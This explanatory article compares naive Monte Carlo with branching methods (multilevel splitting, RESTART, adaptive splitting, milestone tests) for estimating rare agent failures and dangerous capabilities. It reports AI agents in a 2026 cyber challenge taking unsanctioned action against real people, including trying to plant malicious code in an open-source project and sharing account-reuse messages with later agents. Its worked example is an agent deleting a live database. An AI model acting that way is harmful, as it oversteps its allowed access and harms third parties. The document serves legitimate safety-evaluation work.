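# Compute efficiency of branching rollouts compared with naive Monte Carlo for AI agents

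## Repeated whole runs, branching runs and how their cost is compared

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. A tester can estimate how often an agent ends in a particular failure by running it many times from the start and taking the share of runs that fail that way. This method is called naive Monte Carlo, and it takes a great deal of compute when the failure is rare. In branching, the tester instead copies the runs that have already moved some way towards the failure and continues only the copies.

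The idea of branching runs is older than AI agents. *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) traces it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris and to nuclear physics, where it is used to estimate how much radiation gets through a shield. Engineers later applied it to losses in telecommunication networks and to aircraft that come too close to each other. In these fields it is known as splitting, or multilevel splitting. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the risk of AI agents, uses the same term for estimates that multiply the chances of getting from one intermediate state to the next.

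### What a run is, and why runs differ

A run is one execution of the agent on a task. It begins with a prompt and a fresh environment, usually a sandbox, which is an isolated virtual machine with its own files and programs. The model reads the prompt and writes text, which may include a tool command. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the output to the transcript, which the model reads before writing again. Each such round is a step, and a run may take a few steps or several hundred before the model marks the task as finished or the run hits a limit.

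Two runs from the same prompt differ because the software draws each token (a word or fragment of a word) at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns to every token in its vocabulary. A slightly unusual draw can lead the agent to open a different file, which changes the text it reads from then on. The environment also adds some variation, for instance through live web pages.

Adding up the probabilities of all outputs that count as failures would avoid sampling, but it is impractical because there are too many possible outputs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* with GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by present standards. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10^47 possible outputs of just ten tokens.

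### Repeating whole runs

P is the probability that a run ends in the failure. The naive estimate of P is the fraction of N independent runs that end in the failure. Each run either fails or doesn't, so its outcome has variance P(1 − P), and the estimate has variance P(1 − P)/N. The relative error is the estimate's standard deviation divided by P, which is about 1/√(NP) when P is small.

A tester who does N runs at failure rate P expects to see NP failures, and the precision of the estimate depends on that number. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. That requires a million runs if P is 1 in 10,000. If P is one in a billion, it requires about 10^11 runs, a figure given by Yang and colleagues. They argue that such low rates matter because more than a billion people might one day have agents running at once. If 1,000 runs produce no failures, the tester can rule out only failure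 rates above roughly 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

Repeating whole runs is enough to measure a common failure. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber-security challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, in the worst case trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. That is a rate of 8.2%, with a relative error of about 30%. About 1,100 runs would reduce the error to 10%, which is a lot of agent time but feasible.

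I would not rely heavily on the 8.2% figure, and neither does AISI, which says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

The pooled figure combines two models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 produced nine of the ten runs in 43 attempts (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced one in 35 (about 3%, based on a single event). The error formula also assumes independent runs, and these were not quite independent because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

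### A branching example with three stages

Suppose a coding agent is asked to tidy up a test server, and the failure is that it deletes a live database. To do this, it must find the database password, log in and then issue the delete command. The tester copies runs at two intermediate points, called levels, which are finding the password and logging in. Every run takes 30 steps. Agents that go wrong find the password at step 10, log in at step 20 and delete the database at step 30. All other runs continue harmlessly to step 30. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

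The tester starts 20 runs, and four of them find the password. The tester saves the complete state of each of the four at that point, including the transcript and everything in the sandbox, and starts five copies from each saved state. The copies start out identical but diverge because the software samples new tokens for each one. Five of these 20 copies log in. The tester makes four copies of each of those five, and two of the 20 new copies delete the database.

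| Stage | Trials | Trials that get through | Pass rate | Steps computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to password | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 520 |
| Password to login | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 350 |
| Login to deletion | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 200 |

The estimate of P is the product of the pass rates, 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. Sixty whole runs would produce 0.3 failures on average, and would produce none about three-quarters of the time.

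Keeping the number of trials at 20 in every stage is called the fixed-effort design. If only three runs had found the password, the tester would have made six copies of each, plus a seventh copy of two runs picked at random. The other design, fixed splitting, sets the number of copies per run in advance and lets the number of trials vary. The next section covers how many levels and copies to use. Real tasks rarely have levels as obvious as a password, so a tester may have to define the levels with a progress score, a number computed from a partial run that is meant to show how close it is to the failure.

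The product of pass rates is an unbiased estimate of P, meaning that it averages out to exactly P over many repetitions of the whole experiment. This can be seen by giving every trial a weight. The 20 starting runs each have weight 1/20, and when the tester makes c copies of a run, each copy gets 1/c of that run's weight. The estimate is the total weight of the trials that end in failure. Here two trials end in failure, each with weight 1/20 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/400, so the estimate is again 0.005.

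We track the sum of weight times v over all trials, where v is the chance that a run in a given state will go on to fail.

- At the start the sum is 20 × 1/20 × P = P.
- Copying leaves it unchanged, since c copies with 1/c of the weight and the same v add up to the original.
- Running a trial forward leaves it unchanged on average, because the chance of failing now is the average of the chances one step later.
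- At the end v is 1 for trials that failed and 0 for the rest, so the sum has become the estimate.

This works without knowing v, whose value at the start of a run is P itself. The argument requires each copy to reproduce the whole state and continue independently of the other copies, but the runs at a level need not resemble each other. L'Ecuyer and colleagues give a shorter proof by induction over the stages, following Garvels (2000). Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock (2021), in *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time*, credit Amrein and Künsch (2011) with finding and resolving an issue in Garvels's original argument.

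Although the estimate is unbiased, with the pass probabilities in the table about 13% of such experiments would lose every trial at some stage and return an estimate of zero.

### Variance weighed against compute

In the ideal case, every run at a level has the same chance of passing the next stage. L'Ecuyer and colleagues' variance formula then gives each stage a factor of 1 + (1 − q)/(nq), where q is the pass probability and n the number of trials. The squared relative error of the branching estimate is the product of these factors minus 1, which here is 1.20 × 1.15 × 1.45 − 1, or almost exactly 1. When runs at a level differ in their chances of passing, copies of the same run tend to succeed or fail together, and the error is larger.

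Sixty naive runs have a squared relative error of 3.3, so comparing 60 trials with 60 runs makes branching look 3.3 times better. Only 20 runs started from the beginning, and comparing with 20 naive runs instead gives 9.9. Both comparisons mislead because the trials differ in length. A trial in the last stage takes 10 steps, while a starting run that never finds the password takes 30. The whole experiment takes 1,070 steps, the equivalent of 35.7 full runs. Of those steps, 780 go to trials that missed the password or the login and had to run to the end before the tester could be sure they had missed. L'Ecuyer and colleagues note that such trials can take up much of the work in splitting generally.

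Multiplying each method's variance by its average compute puts methods on a common scale. *Efficiency-Improvement Techniques* (Haas, 2020) derives this rule from a fixed compute budget. If one repetition of a method uses c units of compute on average and has variance s², a budget of B units allows about B/c repetitions, and their average has variance of about s²c/B. The method with the smaller s²c is therefore more precise at any budget.

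Kahalé (2021), in *On the effective dimension and multilevel Monte Carlo*, starts instead from a target precision, calculates the time required, and gets the same product, plus at most the time for one extra repetition. (Multilevel Monte Carlo is a different technique from multilevel splitting.) The principle goes back at least to Hammersley and Handscomb (1964), and Glynn and Whitt (1992), in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators*, supported it with a limit theorem for large budgets.

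Dividing the variance by P² gives the squared relative error, and multiplying that by the expected compute gives the work-normalised variance. Lower values are better. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) notes that this measure does not depend on the number of repetitions, because doubling them halves the variance and doubles the compute.

The work-normalised variance of naive Monte Carlo is C(1 − P)/P, where C is the average compute per run, or about C/P when P is small. The gain of a branching method is this figure divided by the method's work-normalised variance. In the example, the values are 199C for naive Monte Carlo and 35.7C for branching, a gain of 5.6. A tester would need 199 whole runs to match the precision that branching reaches with the compute of about 36.

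That leaves out the fork cost, which is all the compute used to start a copy. The example starts 40 copies. If starting each one takes as much compute as 10 steps, the gain drops to 4.1. If it takes as much as about 122 steps, or four whole runs, the gain is 1 and branching saves nothing.

The total should also include one-off compute. Yang and colleagues use a different technique, importance sampling, in which they sample from a model altered to fail more often and then correct for the alteration. Training the altered model takes compute, but after that 128 samples per estimate are usually enough to get within about an order of magnitude of the true value. Counting both training and sampling, they report an average gain of more than 800 for simple events rarer than one in ten million, on small models. Haas also notes the extra programming, which compute figures don't include.

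### What to count as compute

So far the comparison has been in steps, with all steps treated as equal. A tester could instead count tokens, seconds on the accelerator chips that run the model, seconds a sandbox is occupied, money, or elapsed time, and the gain from branching depends on which unit is used.

The model reads the whole transcript at every step, so without a cache of text it has already processed, it reads about 30 times as many tokens at step 30 as at step 1. Branching spends much of its effort on late steps, so it compares less favorably when measured in tokens. Sandbox time depends on where in the run the slow tool calls occur. The table shows four versions of the same experiment, all excluding fork cost.

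| Unit | Cost of the branching experiment, in whole runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 35.7 | 5.6 |
| Tokens read, no cache | 42.3 | 4.7 |
| Sandbox time, last ten steps ten times slower | 47.2 | 4.2 |
| Sandbox time, first ten steps ten times slower | 23.9 | 8.3 |

The variance is identical in all four rows. Branching does best when the most resource-intensive part of a run comes early, because copies made later do not repeat it. Monetary cost combines the other units at the provider's rates, so a price change can alter the gain even if the experiment stays the same.

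*Variance-based sensitivity analysis and orthogonal approximations for stochastic models* (2013) compares methods at equal numbers of simulations, so that the results do not depend on the program or the computer. That was reasonable because timing tests had shown similar running times for all the methods. Agent trials that start at different points in a run may not have similar running times, so comparing equal numbers of them may be unfair.

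Unlike the other measures, elapsed time does not add up across machines. A tester with 199 machines can do all the naive runs at once and finish in 30 steps, the length of one run. In fixed-effort branching, every trial in a stage must finish before the tester knows how many copies to make, so it takes 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 steps however many machines there are. On a single machine, branching is faster, taking 1,070 steps against 5,970 for the naive runs. Fixed splitting avoids the waiting because the tester knows the number of copies in advance and can make them as soon as a run reaches a level.

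## A chain of equal stages: how many levels and how many copies

The database example had three stages because the story had three obvious steps. To work out how many levels a tester should use and how many copies to make at each, simulation researchers start from a simpler case. A run fails if it passes m stages in a row, each with the same pass probability q, and its chances depend only on the level it has reached. The failure probability is then P = q^m. If P is 1 in 10,000 and there are four stages, q is 1 in 10.

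No agent behaves as neatly as a chain of equal stages, but this case shows roughly how much compute branching could save if nothing went wrong. The standard advice on how many levels to use also comes from it.

The oldest advice, from Kahn and Harris in 1951, is to split a particle in two when it moves into a more important region, give each copy half the weight, and let the two continue independently. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues quote this advice in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (1999) and interpret it as a pass probability of 1/2 and a splitting factor of 2. Later authors found that whether 2 is the right number depends on how the computation in each trial is counted.

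### The variance

In the fixed-effort design, every stage has n trials, and the number that pass is binomial, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The pass rate (passes divided by n) has mean q and variance q(1 − q)/n. The mean of its square is the squared mean plus the variance, q² + q(1 − q)/n. Dividing by q² gives 1 + (1 − q)/(nq), the factor that each stage contributed in the database example.

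The estimate of P is the product of the m pass rates. If the pass rates are independent, the average square of the product is the product of the average squares, so the squared relative error is

(1 + (1 − q)/(nq))^m − 1.

Multiplying out the bracket gives m(1 − q)/(nq), then a term with n² in the denominator, then smaller ones. The first term dominates when n is much larger than (m − 1)(1 − q)/q, a condition that L'Ecuyer and colleagues state explicitly. What remains is

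relative variance ≈ m(1 − q)/(nq).

So each stage adds the same amount of error, and the errors of the stages simply add up.

The condition on n matters at sample sizes an agent tester might use. With P at 1 in 10,000 and six stages, q is about 0.215 and (m − 1)(1 − q)/q is about 18. The short formula is close to the exact one at 1,000 trials per stage (0.0218 against 0.0220), but it is too low at 100 trials (0.218 against 0.239) and at 20 (1.09 against 1.73). With 20 trials per stage, nearly 5% of experiments would also have a stage where every trial fails.

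L'Ecuyer and colleagues give an extreme example with P = 10^−20, 20 stages, q = 1/10 and 1,000 trials per stage. The variance is about 1.8 × 10^−41, compared with 10^−23 for 1,000 naive runs. They call the setting oversimplified and offer the comparison only as an order of magnitude.

They also ran a less artificial test on two queues in series, where customers leaving the first join the second. The rare event was the second queue reaching 30 customers before both queues emptied, which has a probability P of about 1.3 × 10^−9. Fixed-effort splitting reduced the variance per trial from 1.3 × 10^−9 under naive Monte Carlo to 1.1 × 10^−16. Dividing the splitting variance by P² gives about 65, which matches an ideal chain with the same P and a pass probability of 0.135, the value L'Ecuyer and colleagues recommend. The closeness of the match is partly luck, since the published figures have only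 two digits, but it suggests that the formula can hold outside textbook cases when the progress score is good.

### If every trial costs a full run

Variance alone would favour as many stages as possible, so the cost of the trials has to come in. Suppose every trial costs as much as a complete run, C, wherever it starts. Call this the full-run rule. There are nm trials, so the work-normalised variance is

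m(1 − q)/(nq) × nmC = C m²(1 − q)/q.

The number of trials n affects the precision of the estimate but cancels out of the gain, as long as n is large enough for the short formula to hold. To get a relative error of 10% with six stages and P at 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 2,200 trials per stage, or 13,000 in all, compared with a million naive runs.

More stages push q up towards 1, which shrinks (1 − q)/q, but they also raise m². To find the balance, substitute m = ln P/ln q and write y for ln q. The quantity to minimise becomes (ln P)² (e^−y − 1)/y², and setting its derivative to zero gives y = 2(e^y − 1). The solution other than zero is y ≈ −1.594, which Lagnoux (2006), in *Rare Event Simulation*, derives for the fixed-splitting design. Hence:

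- q ≈ 0.2
- splitting factor = 1/q ≈ 5
- m ≈ 0.63 ln(1/P)

The best q does not depend on P. A rarer failure calls for more levels, with the same five copies at each.

Lagnoux's example has P = 10^−12 and a budget of 1,000 trials. The recipe gives 16 levels, and so 17 stages, with five copies at each level and 59 runs at the start. By the variance formula, the relative error with that budget is about 109%, so the estimate would be good to an order of magnitude at best. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 118,000 trials, compared with 10^14 runs for naive Monte Carlo.

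Many papers instead recommend q = e^−2 ≈ 0.135, with a splitting factor of about 7.4. The inventors of RESTART, a variant of branching that deletes most copies that fall back, recommended it in 1994, and Garvels and Kroese (1998), in *A Comparison of RESTART Implementations*, derived it for the fixed-effort design. The difference from 0.2 comes entirely from an approximation. The argument, which L'Ecuyer and colleagues reproduce, drops the factor (1 − q) on the grounds that q is small, and minimises m²/q instead. The logarithm of m²/q is 2 ln m + ln(1/P)/m, whose derivative is zero at m = ln(1/P)/2, which gives q = P^(1/m) = e^−2. But at the true optimum q is about 0.2, so the dropped factor is about 0.8 rather than 1.

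In practice the choice of q hardly matters, because the work-normalised variance changes little around its minimum. It is 3% above the minimum at q = e^−2 and within 16% of it anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4. Kahn and Harris's q = 1/2 takes only 35% more compute than the best value.

At the best q, the work-normalised variance is about 1.54 C (ln P)², compared with about C/P for naive Monte Carlo. As P falls, (ln P)² grows much more slowly than 1/P, so branching helps a lot with very rare failures and little with common ones. It is about 3,400 times as efficient as naive Monte Carlo at a failure rate of 1 in a million, 76 times at 1 in 10,000 and 3 times at 1 in 100. At 8.2%, the rate in AISI's cyber-security challenge, the ratio would be about 1.1, which is too small to justify the programming.

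### If a trial costs only its own stage

Now suppose a trial stops as soon as its stage is over, whether or not it passed, and that starting a copy is free. With stages of equal length, a trial costs C/m, and the nm trials together cost nC. The work-normalised variance under this stage-only rule is

C m(1 − q)/q = C m(P^(−1/m) − 1).

This falls with every added stage and approaches C ln(1/P), so each new level helps, but by less than the one before. Adding a level uses no extra compute here, because n trials cover every part of the run once, however many levels divide it. The extra level just gives the tester one more chance to replace runs that have fallen behind with copies of runs that haven't.

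Lagnoux treats both rules as special cases of a function h(q), the average compute used by a trial whose chance of passing is q. The best number of levels depends mostly on how h(q) behaves as q approaches 1, where nearly every trial passes. Take a walker on the number line who starts at 0, steps up or down with equal probability, and stops on reaching −1 or k. The chance of reaching k is 1/(k + 1), and the walk takes k steps on average, so h(q) is 1/q − 1 steps. This goes to zero as q approaches 1, and the optimum is infinitely many levels.

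If the cost is 1/q instead, it never drops below 1, however easy the stage. The best q is then about 0.52, with two copies per level and, for P = 10^−12, 41 levels. Even if the cost goes to zero as stages get easier, adding levels doesn't always help. Lagnoux gives a cost function that goes to zero but stays almost flat for middling values of q, and for the same P the optimum is 26 levels.

### Which rule fits an agent

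The choice depends on how early the tester can tell that a trial has failed. If a progress score defines the levels, a trial passes when its score first reaches the next level, which may not happen until step 29 of 30. The tester therefore can't rule out a pass before the trial ends, so the compute used is closer to what the full-run rule assumes.

The same problem is worse in the simulation literature. A queue that has grown to 25 customers takes longer to empty than one that has grown to 5, so trials that fail from a high level use more compute than trials that fail from a low one. One of the two cost models in Glasserman and colleagues therefore assumes that a trial's compute rises in proportion to its level. Agent runs have an end, so copies made later use less compute. A copy made at step 20 of 30 has at most ten steps left, so the full-run rule overestimates its compute.

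Checkpoints at fixed step numbers fit the stage-only rule. If every run pauses at step 10, for example, each trial takes exactly ten steps. The tester then scores all the runs, copies the promising ones and drops the rest. If a dropped run could have gone on to fail, the estimate is too low on average.

Russian roulette, another idea from Kahn and Harris, fixes this. The tester keeps a low-scoring run with probability 1/r and multiplies its weight by r if it survives, to account for the deleted runs. L'Ecuyer and colleagues prove that several versions of this method are unbiased. In their queue test, it made splitting roughly three times as efficient. However, the survivors carry unequal weights, which adds variance that the formula for equal stages leaves out.

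In the database example, the full-run rule gives a gain of 3.3 and the stage-only rule gives 9.9, both misleading. The correct gain, 5.6, lies between them because trials that reached the next level stopped there, while those that missed it ran to the end.

That pattern gives a third rule, the run-out rule. Suppose the runs that pass reach evenly spaced levels at evenly spaced steps. A failing trial uses the rest of its run, which averages (m + 1)/(2m) of a full run over the m stages. A passing trial uses 1/m of a full run. The experiment takes as much compute as n[(1 − q)(m + 1)/2 + q] full runs. The table applies all three rules to P = 1 in 10,000, and assumes that forking takes no compute and that there are enough trials for the short variance formula to hold.

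| Stages (m) | Pass probability (q) | Gain, full-run rule | Gain, run-out rule | Gain, stage-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 25 | 34 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 69 | 118 | 278 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 76 | 155 | 458 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 66 | 178 | 661 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 31 | 192 | 927 |
| No limit | towards 1 | towards 0 | 194 | 1,086 |

With six stages, the same experiment saves a factor of 76, 155 or 458, depending only on when the tester can stop a trial. The stopping rule therefore affects the gain more than the choice of q can. The first few levels provide most of the gain under every rule. Four stages bring a gain of at least 69, and under the run-out rule, going from ten stages to thirty adds only 8%. An agent that takes 30 steps cannot have more than 30 stages, since a tester can copy it only between steps.

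The table assumes that forks are free and that all stages cost the same. If forks had a cost, the stage-only rule would also have an optimal number of levels. If stages differ in cost, *A Preliminary Study of Optimal Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (Shortle and Chen, 2008) gives each stage a number of trials proportional to 1/√(cost × pass probability).

The table's most important assumption is that all runs at a level are equally likely to succeed. When they aren't, there is a second source of variance, which *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (Lagnoux and Lezaud, 2018) separates from the variance due to the number and position of the levels.

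### A set number of copies or a set number of trials

So far n has been the same in every stage. In fixed splitting it varies, because the tester makes a set number of copies, c, of every run that reaches a level. Starting with n runs gives an average of ncq trials in the second stage, n(cq)² in the third, and so on, so the average stays at n only if c = 1/q.

With exactly that factor, the relative variance of fixed splitting is m(1 − q)/(nq) with no further terms, so there is no condition on n. With six stages and 20 runs at the start, this is 1.09, compared with 1.73 for fixed effort. As failures become rarer at a given q, the number of stages grows, and fixed splitting keeps its theoretical efficiency while fixed effort with a constant n slowly loses it. The best factor is rarely a whole number, but Glasserman and colleagues show that a tester can draw the number of copies at random as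 long as the average is right. For a factor of 4.64, that means making five copies 64% of the time and four copies otherwise.

The tester has to choose the factor before knowing q, which the experiment is meant to measure. Suppose the tester expects q = 0.2, sets the factor to 5 and starts 100 runs through six stages. The table shows what happens if the guess is off by 0.1 in either direction.

| True q | Trials in all six stages | Trials that end in the failure | Compute for the same precision, relative to the right factor |
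|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 197 | 0.3 | 3.4 times |
| 0.2 | 600 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2,078 | 228 | 1.6 times |

These are averages. The last column combines Lagnoux's variance formula with the full-run rule. At q = 0.3, about 11 times as many trials end in the failure as planned, and the experiment uses three and a half times its compute budget. At q = 0.1, fewer than 2% of the planned failures occur, and most experiments of this size would record no failures.

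The two mistakes are equally wasteful, though they look very different to the tester. For example, the work-normalised variance rises by the same factor whether cq is 2 or 1/2, through more work in the first case and higher variance in the second. The loss compounds with each stage, so with 20 stages instead of six, a true q of 0.3 would raise the compute needed by a factor of 50.

Fixed effort avoids this because the tester sees how many runs have reached the level before deciding how often to copy each. If q is smaller than expected, each survivor gets more copies. Garvels and Kroese compared the designs in theory and in experiments and concluded that fixing the effort per stage is generally better. They also found that, for a given effort, copying every surviving run equally often is better than picking a run at random for each new trial. Random picking can skip some survivors and copy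 others many times, which needlessly adds variance. The database example followed their advice.

L'Ecuyer and colleagues qualify the first conclusion, noting that fixed splitting can do better with ideal splitting factors. They prefer fixed effort in practice because nobody knows those factors beforehand. That seems right for agents too, since a tester may not know whether one run in three or one in thirty will pass a stage.

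Fixed effort takes more storage than fixed splitting, because the tester has to save the state of every run that reaches a level and hold it until the stage is finished. With fixed splitting, the tester can follow one run to its end, then its most recent copies, then the earlier ones, so they need at most one saved state per level. The extra storage matters more for an agent, whose state includes a whole sandbox, than for a queue, whose state is a couple of numbers.

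### RESTART

A third design, RESTART, aims to reduce the compute spent on unsuccessful trials. Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano introduced it in 1991, with telecommunication networks in mind. Every time a run rises through a level, it splits into a fixed number of copies, one of which is tagged as the original. The simulation deletes any other copy as soon as it drops below the level where it was made. The number of runs that continue to the end without reaching the failure therefore never exceeds the number at the start.

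The drawback is more variance. The number of runs that reach a given level fluctuates more than in fixed effort, and copies share a longer history, so they tend to succeed or fail together. L'Ecuyer and colleagues report that neither method is better in all cases. Budde and Hartmanns cite more recent papers, one theoretical and one empirical, that found an advantage in prolonging the retrials, that is, letting copies fall further before deleting them.

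RESTART's inventors recommended q = e^−2 in 1994, based on a rough analysis. After a more careful analysis in 2002, they recommended q = 1/2 and two copies, the smallest possible split. A possible reason, based on the stage-only rule, is that many easy levels are more efficient than a few hard ones when getting rid of a failing copy takes little compute.

RESTART can help an agent tester only if copies can fall back below a level. This can happen when the level is based on a score that can go down again, such as a monitor's rating of how suspicious the transcript looks. RESTART would then delete copies that have returned to harmless work. It would save nothing if the level is a milestone that can't be undone, such as finding the password.

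### Letting the runs set the levels

All three designs still need someone to place the levels so that each stage has about the same pass probability. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) analyses a method that places them during the experiment. The tester chooses the share of runs that should pass each stage, say three-quarters, and sets the next level at the score that three-quarters of the current runs exceed. Copies of those runs replace the rest, and the procedure repeats until the level reaches the score that counts as failure.

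Cérou and Guyader prove that, when the number of runs is large, the adaptive method, which uses the same runs both to place the levels and to estimate the pass rates, has the same variance as fixed levels in the best possible positions. Their proof is for simulations that modify random objects a little at a time, whereas an agent tester would continue a transcript, but the way of choosing levels is the same.

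A pass probability of three-quarters is much higher than the full-run rule's 0.2. At P = 1 in 10,000, it requires about 32 stages, which makes m(1 − q)/q equal to 10.7. The lowest possible value is 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000.

The method can go further still and remove just one run at a time. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case*, work this out exactly. The steps are:

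1. Do n complete runs and record the highest score each one reached.
2. Remove the run with the lowest maximum.
3. Replace it with a new run that starts from that score and continues to the end.
4. Repeat until every run has reached the failure.

Each round multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of starting runs. With 100 starting runs and 916 rounds, the estimate is 0.99^916, or about 1 in 10,000.

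The number of rounds follows a Poisson distribution with mean n ln(1/P), and the squared relative error is P^(−1/n) − 1, which is close to ln(1/P)/n. This approximation is the limit of m(1 − q)/(nq) for very many stages, because removing one run in a hundred amounts to a stage with q = 0.99. With n = 100 and P at 1 in 10,000, the method needs 921 replacements on average, or 1,021 runs including the initial 100, and its relative error is 31%. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 104,000 runs for the same precision.

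For large n, Bréhier and colleagues find a work-normalised variance of C[(ln P)² + ln(1/P)], counting every replacement as a full run. For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 this is 94C, a gain of 106 over naive Monte Carlo, compared with at most 76 for fixed effort when its trials are also counted as full runs. The method does better because it keeps the runs above the level and simulates only replacements for the removed ones, whereas fixed effort simulates n new trials in every stage. By the same formula, the method beats naive Monte Carlo whenever the failure probability is below about one in six.

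Even 106 understates the gain for an agent, because a replacement that starts partway through a run uses less compute than a full run. If replacements start halfway on average, the gain is 194. The limit in the run-out column of the table is also 194, because it is the same calculation approached differently.

A tester can also remove k runs at a time. Bréhier and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any k, provided that the last factor is the share of runs that have reached the failure. An earlier version of the method, from 2005, had a small bias. Bréhier and colleagues also show that k = 1 gives the lowest variance and uses the least compute. A larger k makes the stages fewer and harder, which raises m(1 − q)/q.

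The advantage of k = 1 is small, though. With 100 runs, removing ten at a time raises the variance by about 5%, but it also needs slightly fewer replacements, so by the paper's compute formula the total compute for a given precision rises by less than 1%. Removing ten takes about 88 rounds of ten runs that can go in parallel, while k = 1 takes 921 rounds of one run each. Removing ten is therefore better when someone is waiting for the results.

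Two of the theory's assumptions are doubtful for agents. The first is that the score varies continuously, so that two runs almost never tie for the lowest place. A score that counts milestones from 0 to 5 will produce ties all the time, and the method cannot place levels more finely than the score allows. The second is that each replacement is a fresh, independent draw from all the runs that could reach the required score. In practice the tester copies one of the survivors, and the copy inherits its peculiarities. Bréhier and colleagues call this assumption "a severe limitation, from a practical viewpoint", and treat their figures as the best performance the method could reach. If the score predicts failure poorly, the copies can all descend from runs that were never likely to fail, and the estimate will usually come out too low. *A Large Deviations Perspective on the Efficiency of Multilevel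 Splitting* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1998) demonstrates this effect for badly placed levels.

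## Milestone tests of dangerous capabilities: starting runs from prepared states

Every design so far copies the agent's own runs, so at least one run has to get through each stage. If none of 20 runs finds the database password, the tester has nothing to copy, and the estimate is zero whatever the chances of success at the later stages. Tests of dangerous capabilities often end this way because they measure whether a model could, for example, acquire money or set up its own servers, and a model that can't may get stuck at the first step every time.

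*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) proposes a way around this. The method splits a task into milestones in a fixed order, starts the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each one, and multiplies the pass rates. The prepared state is a human-written solution to everything before that milestone. In the database example, the tester would write the password into the transcript and start 20 trials from there, without waiting for a run to find it.

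In these tests, P is the chance that a run completes the dangerous task. Here, a miss is a trial that doesn't get through its milestone.

The proof that branching gives an unbiased estimate depends on starting copies from states that the agent reached by itself, in the proportions in which it reaches them. A prepared state is instead a single state that a person chose. An agent that finds the password by itself may have a transcript with dead ends or useful notes that the prepared transcript lacks, so the product of pass rates can be too high or too low. But prepared states let the tester gather evidence about milestones that no run has reached.

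A tester can also save starting states from the agent's own attempts. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that does this for agents that operate graphical software. Whenever an attempt passes a milestone check, the system saves the workspace and the agent's context, and later attempts start from there. It also keeps some failed states that look recoverable, because it is meant to explore the later parts of long tasks, not to estimate a rate.

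### How far off the product can be

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the milestone method on ten tasks involving a command line, Python code, logic and arithmetic. They chose tasks in which each step depends on the one before, which favours the method. For each task they did 100 full runs and 100 trials per milestone, using GPT-4o or, on easier tasks, GPT-3.5.

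Each trial continued a transcript picked at random from those that had passed the previous milestone, rather than starting from a human-written solution, so the experiment was really fixed-effort branching. It shows problems with milestones that occur even when the agent itself produced the starting states.

Strict grading of the full runs required the correct value at every milestone, in order, while loose grading required only the correct final answer. The table shows six of the ten tasks.

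| Task | Product of pass rates | Upper end of its 97.5% interval | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent_script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| marathon_pace | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| fibonacci_square | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| scavenger_hunt | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| freon_volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| food_sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |

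Under strict grading, the product was a good estimate. The success rate from full runs fell outside the interval for only one task, agent_script, and this is weak evidence of a problem because the task's 1% rate came from a single success in 100 runs. When only the final answer counted, the rate from full runs was above the interval for seven of the ten tasks and inside it for the other three. For two of the seven, the gap was under two percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 100 runs, but for scavenger_hunt the rate from full runs was twice the estimate.

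The method's estimates are too low because agents find the right answer by routes that skip a milestone or take the milestones in another order. In the database example, an agent that came across a terminal already logged in could delete the database without finding the password, and the product of pass rates would leave that route out. Branching has the same weakness whenever its levels are milestones that a run can bypass. In a safety test, underestimating a capability is worse than overestimating it. The underestimation is probably worse on realistic tasks, such as debugging a large program, where the agent can start in many places.

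On the task agent_script, the choice of starting state changed the estimated success rate by a factor of about 40. Only seven of the 100 trials passed the first milestone, and their work was poor. Starting the second milestone from their solutions gave an estimate of 0.1% for the whole task. When the team reran it from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%. Neither estimate was close to the 1% success rate in full runs.

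Højmark and colleagues prove that, when each milestone gets as many trials as there would be full runs, the product of the estimated milestone success rates has lower variance than the success rate estimated from full runs. The formula for a chain of stages implies the same result.

Phuong and colleagues used a second method for tasks that the agent could not solve even with milestones. An expert reads several possible next messages, ranked by their probability under the model, and picks the first that makes progress. Picking message number i multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so the estimate halves even when the model's top choice is right. Eight such steps give 1/256, or 0.4%, which was the method's estimate for a task of eight trivial doublings that the agent solved in 96% of full runs.

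Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still recommends milestones, but for detecting gradual improvement that a pass-or-fail test would miss. A bias in P matters less for this purpose, provided it stays about the same from one model to the next.

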